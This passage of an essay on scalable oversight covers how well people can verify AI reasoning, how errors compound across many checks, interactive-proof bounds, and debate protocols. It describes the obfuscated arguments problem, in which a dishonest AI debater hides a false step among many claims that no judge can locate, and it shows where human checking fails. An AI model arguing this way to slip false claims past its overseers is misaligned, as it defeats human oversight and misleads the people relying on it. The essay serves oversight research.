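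Without the list, all ten scientists noticed that the AI had misinterpreted their papers, but only one noticed invented citation details, and that was because the AI had got that scientist's own name wrong. With the list, eight noticed such details according to the paper's table, though its text names only five. The study had no control group, so a second reading might have revealed some of these errors even without the list. It also counted the errors the scientists reported, so it doesn't provide a catch rate or a false alarm rate.

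The list seems to have helped the scientists most with errors they could have found by checking, and least with errors that required understanding. The scientists already knew the papers as well as anyone could, so the study shows that a list can help experts, but not whether it can make up for a lack of expertise. A list might still help a non-expert with the simplest checks, such as whether a cited page exists.

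Recent experiments that break a task into steps for people without the relevant knowledge are hard to find. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) tested ways of presenting multi-step solutions, but the problems were school mathematics and the participants were at least undergraduates. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) instead tested whether it is easier to criticise a critique than to criticise the original work. Virk and Liu's survey is more direct evidence than either, although only nine or ten people judged each version of a task.

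### How mistakes add up

A long argument gives the overseer many chances to make a mistake. Suppose an overseer wrongly flags 5% of sound steps and rejects an argument if any step fails. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of rejecting a sound argument with 20 steps is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

To reduce this to 5%, the overseer could wrongly flag only about 0.26% of sound steps. This makes Ought's 58% false alarm rate less surprising. Each claim depended on about 32 separate judgments, and under the settings Ought chose, one very sceptical judge could cause a claim to be rejected. If the judgments were independent, a chance of less than 3% per judgment of rejecting a true claim would produce that rate.

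Having many steps also makes it harder to tell a faulty argument from a sound one. If H and F are the catch rate and false alarm rate for single steps, and a faulty argument has one faulty step out of n, the catch rate minus the false alarm rate for whole arguments is

(H − F)(1 − F)^(n−1)

Suppose an overseer judges each step of a 20-step argument (n = 20) independently, flagging a faulty step with probability H = 0.5 and a sound step with probability F = 0.05. If the overseer rejects any argument with a flagged step, they reject 81% of arguments with one faulty step and 64% of sound arguments. The difference between the two rates is 45 percentage points for a single step but only 17 for the whole argument. Breaking an argument into steps therefore improves the final verdict only if it makes each step much easier to judge.

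Checking tools can add to the false alarms. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a tool that splits each step of an AI's reasoning into small factual queries and searches the web for evidence. It flags a step whenever the sources conflict or it finds no evidence. The designers chose this rule to catch as many errors as possible, and they rely on the user to decide which flagged steps are actually wrong.

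The arithmetic is more favourable when every check has a chance of exposing the same false claim. If the claim passes each check half the time, it survives five independent checks only about 3% of the time. But an overseer's mistakes are rarely independent. Suppose that the overseer lacks the relevant knowledge for 40% of false claims, which pass each check 95% of the time, while the other 60% pass each check 20% of the time. The average pass rate is still 50%, but the share that survive all five checks is

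0.4 × 0.95^5 + 0.6 × 0.2^5 ≈ 0.31

This is about ten times as many as with independent checks. If an overseer missed an error because they didn't know the subject, repeating the check does little good.

### When passed checks justify acceptance

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out how many passed checks a person needs before accepting an AI's claim. They build on interactive proofs, in which a verifier with limited computing power questions a powerful prover it doesn't trust. In their version the verifier is a person who may make mistakes.

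The method needs two bounds for each round. One is q, the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly. The other is c, the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly. A false claim then passes the round with a probability of at most

1 − c(1 − q)

The person rejects the claim as soon as a check fails or time runs out. They accept it once the product of these probabilities over all rounds so far has fallen to a chosen limit δ, such as 5%.

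Under the main theorem, the person accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, however the AI adapts its answers. A second theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that the person accepts a true claim. If there are enough rounds to reach the limit, this bound is a × c multiplied over all the rounds, where a is the lowest chance that an honest AI gives an adequate answer.

Neither theorem assumes that the rounds are independent, but the bounds must hold for every claim and after every possible exchange, so an average success rate isn't enough. In the example with five checks, false claims pass the first check 50% of the time. Those that pass the first four then pass the fifth about 95% of the time, because nearly all of them are claims that the overseer knows nothing about. The only safe bound is therefore 0.95 per check, and it takes 59 checks to bring a false claim's chance of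 passing them all below 5%.

For some tasks, q can be bounded mathematically. For example, a person can check an AI's multiplication of two matrices (large tables of numbers) with a shortcut that uses randomly chosen 0s and 1s and catches a wrong result at least half the time. Under assumed rates of human error, Zhang and colleagues calculate that someone using five such checks would accept a wrong result at most 3.3% of the time. Someone who redid the whole multiplication once would accept a wrong result at most 6.2% of the time, because the longer task leaves more room for slips. If the full multiplication were half as demanding as assumed, that bound would fall to 3.4%.

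Random checks are inefficient when an error affects only one part of the work. Suppose a conference schedule has to meet 100 requirements, such as never putting a speaker in two rooms at once, and it violates one of them. An organiser who picks requirements at random and checks them correctly 90% of the time needs more than 300 passed checks to reach the 5% limit. Checking the whole list twice would take only 200 checks, and would miss the violation about 1% of the time if the organiser's mistakes were independent.

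Zhang and colleagues have not measured these bounds for people. They expect c to depend on expertise, so the method doesn't remove the need for knowledge. They also report simulations in which one AI questioned another without following the prescribed checks. When Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the stronger Sonnet 4.6 about GPQA Diamond, it accepted 15% of initially wrong answers unchanged and 67% of initially right ones. On a harder set of questions, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones. They suggest this may be because a verifier without enough knowledge challenges only the claims it partly understands.

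### When nobody can find the faulty step

A debate could in principle make random checks unnecessary, because the opposing AI would point to the faulty step. But sometimes the opponent can't find it either. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates between people about physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument for a wrong answer in which neither side knew which step was false. The honest debater could say only that a mistake existed somewhere. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

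For example, a computer can quickly show that a 600-digit number isn't prime, even if no known method could find its factors in a reasonable time. Suppose the number is the product of two large primes, and a dishonest debater claims that it is prime. The debater divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into a thousand ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters know that one of these thousand claims is false, but neither knows which, and a judge who picks a claim at random will pick a true one 99.9% of the time.

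An honest argument may also be long and depend on every step, so a dishonest opponent can object that it must contain a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to recognise the trick with the ranges, but they could not find an easy way to tell the dishonest physics arguments from honest ones. In their examples, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about individual claims to reach the right verdict, and they think this requirement is probably unreasonable. Small differences in confidence compound over many steps. An argument with 30 independent steps has a 74% chance of being right if each step has a 99% chance, but only a 29% chance if each step has a 96% chance.

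The problem also limits how far decomposition can make up for a lack of expertise. Barnes and Christiano argue that experts can often be justifiably 90% confident in an answer without being able to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Experts use concepts that keep their arguments short, and they may trust those concepts because of long experience. Without the concepts, an argument can become so long that nobody can reliably find its flaws. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate may let people trust only arguments that are short enough to check or robust enough to survive a few errors.

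*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) suggests dividing supervision by field instead of by step for tasks that don't break down easily. Each specialist only has to rule out answers within their own expertise. This reduces how much any one person needs to know, but it still depends on experts.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose rules under which the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. In their prover-estimator debate, one AI, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, judges how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process with that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge. If the prover chose the right direction, it earns more the further off the estimate was.

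If one of ten subclaims is false and neither AI knows which, the estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true and still reject the overall claim, because it estimates that exactly one is false. If the prover picks a subclaim at random, it will probably be true, and the estimate will be off by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw among ten further subclaims in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point, so the prover gains very little by hiding it.

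Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any dishonest prover, some estimator can beat it on average with only somewhat more computation. This extra computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so that number has to be small. The proof gives no practical way to construct the estimator, so developers would have to find it through training.

An honest prover can win only if it can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cause only a small doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a chance ρε of changing, where ρ is a fairly small number. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find it effective. The claim that most studies support the drug has a ρ of 4, so if each study has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, the claim has at most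 a 4% chance of being wrong. A proof that needs all of its 20 steps has a ρ of 20.

If the prover can't find a stable argument, the protocol rejects its claim even when the claim is correct. This is safer than accepting a false claim, but it could rule out many mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a future protocol could check those in Lean instead.

The work is theoretical, and an earlier version had an error in its main theorem that the authors have since corrected. The guarantee covers the average reward over many questions, so the judge may still get an individual question wrong. The proof also treats the person's answer to the last subclaim as correct. If that subclaim is about whether a study used the right statistical method, a layperson could easily get it wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human errors to future work.
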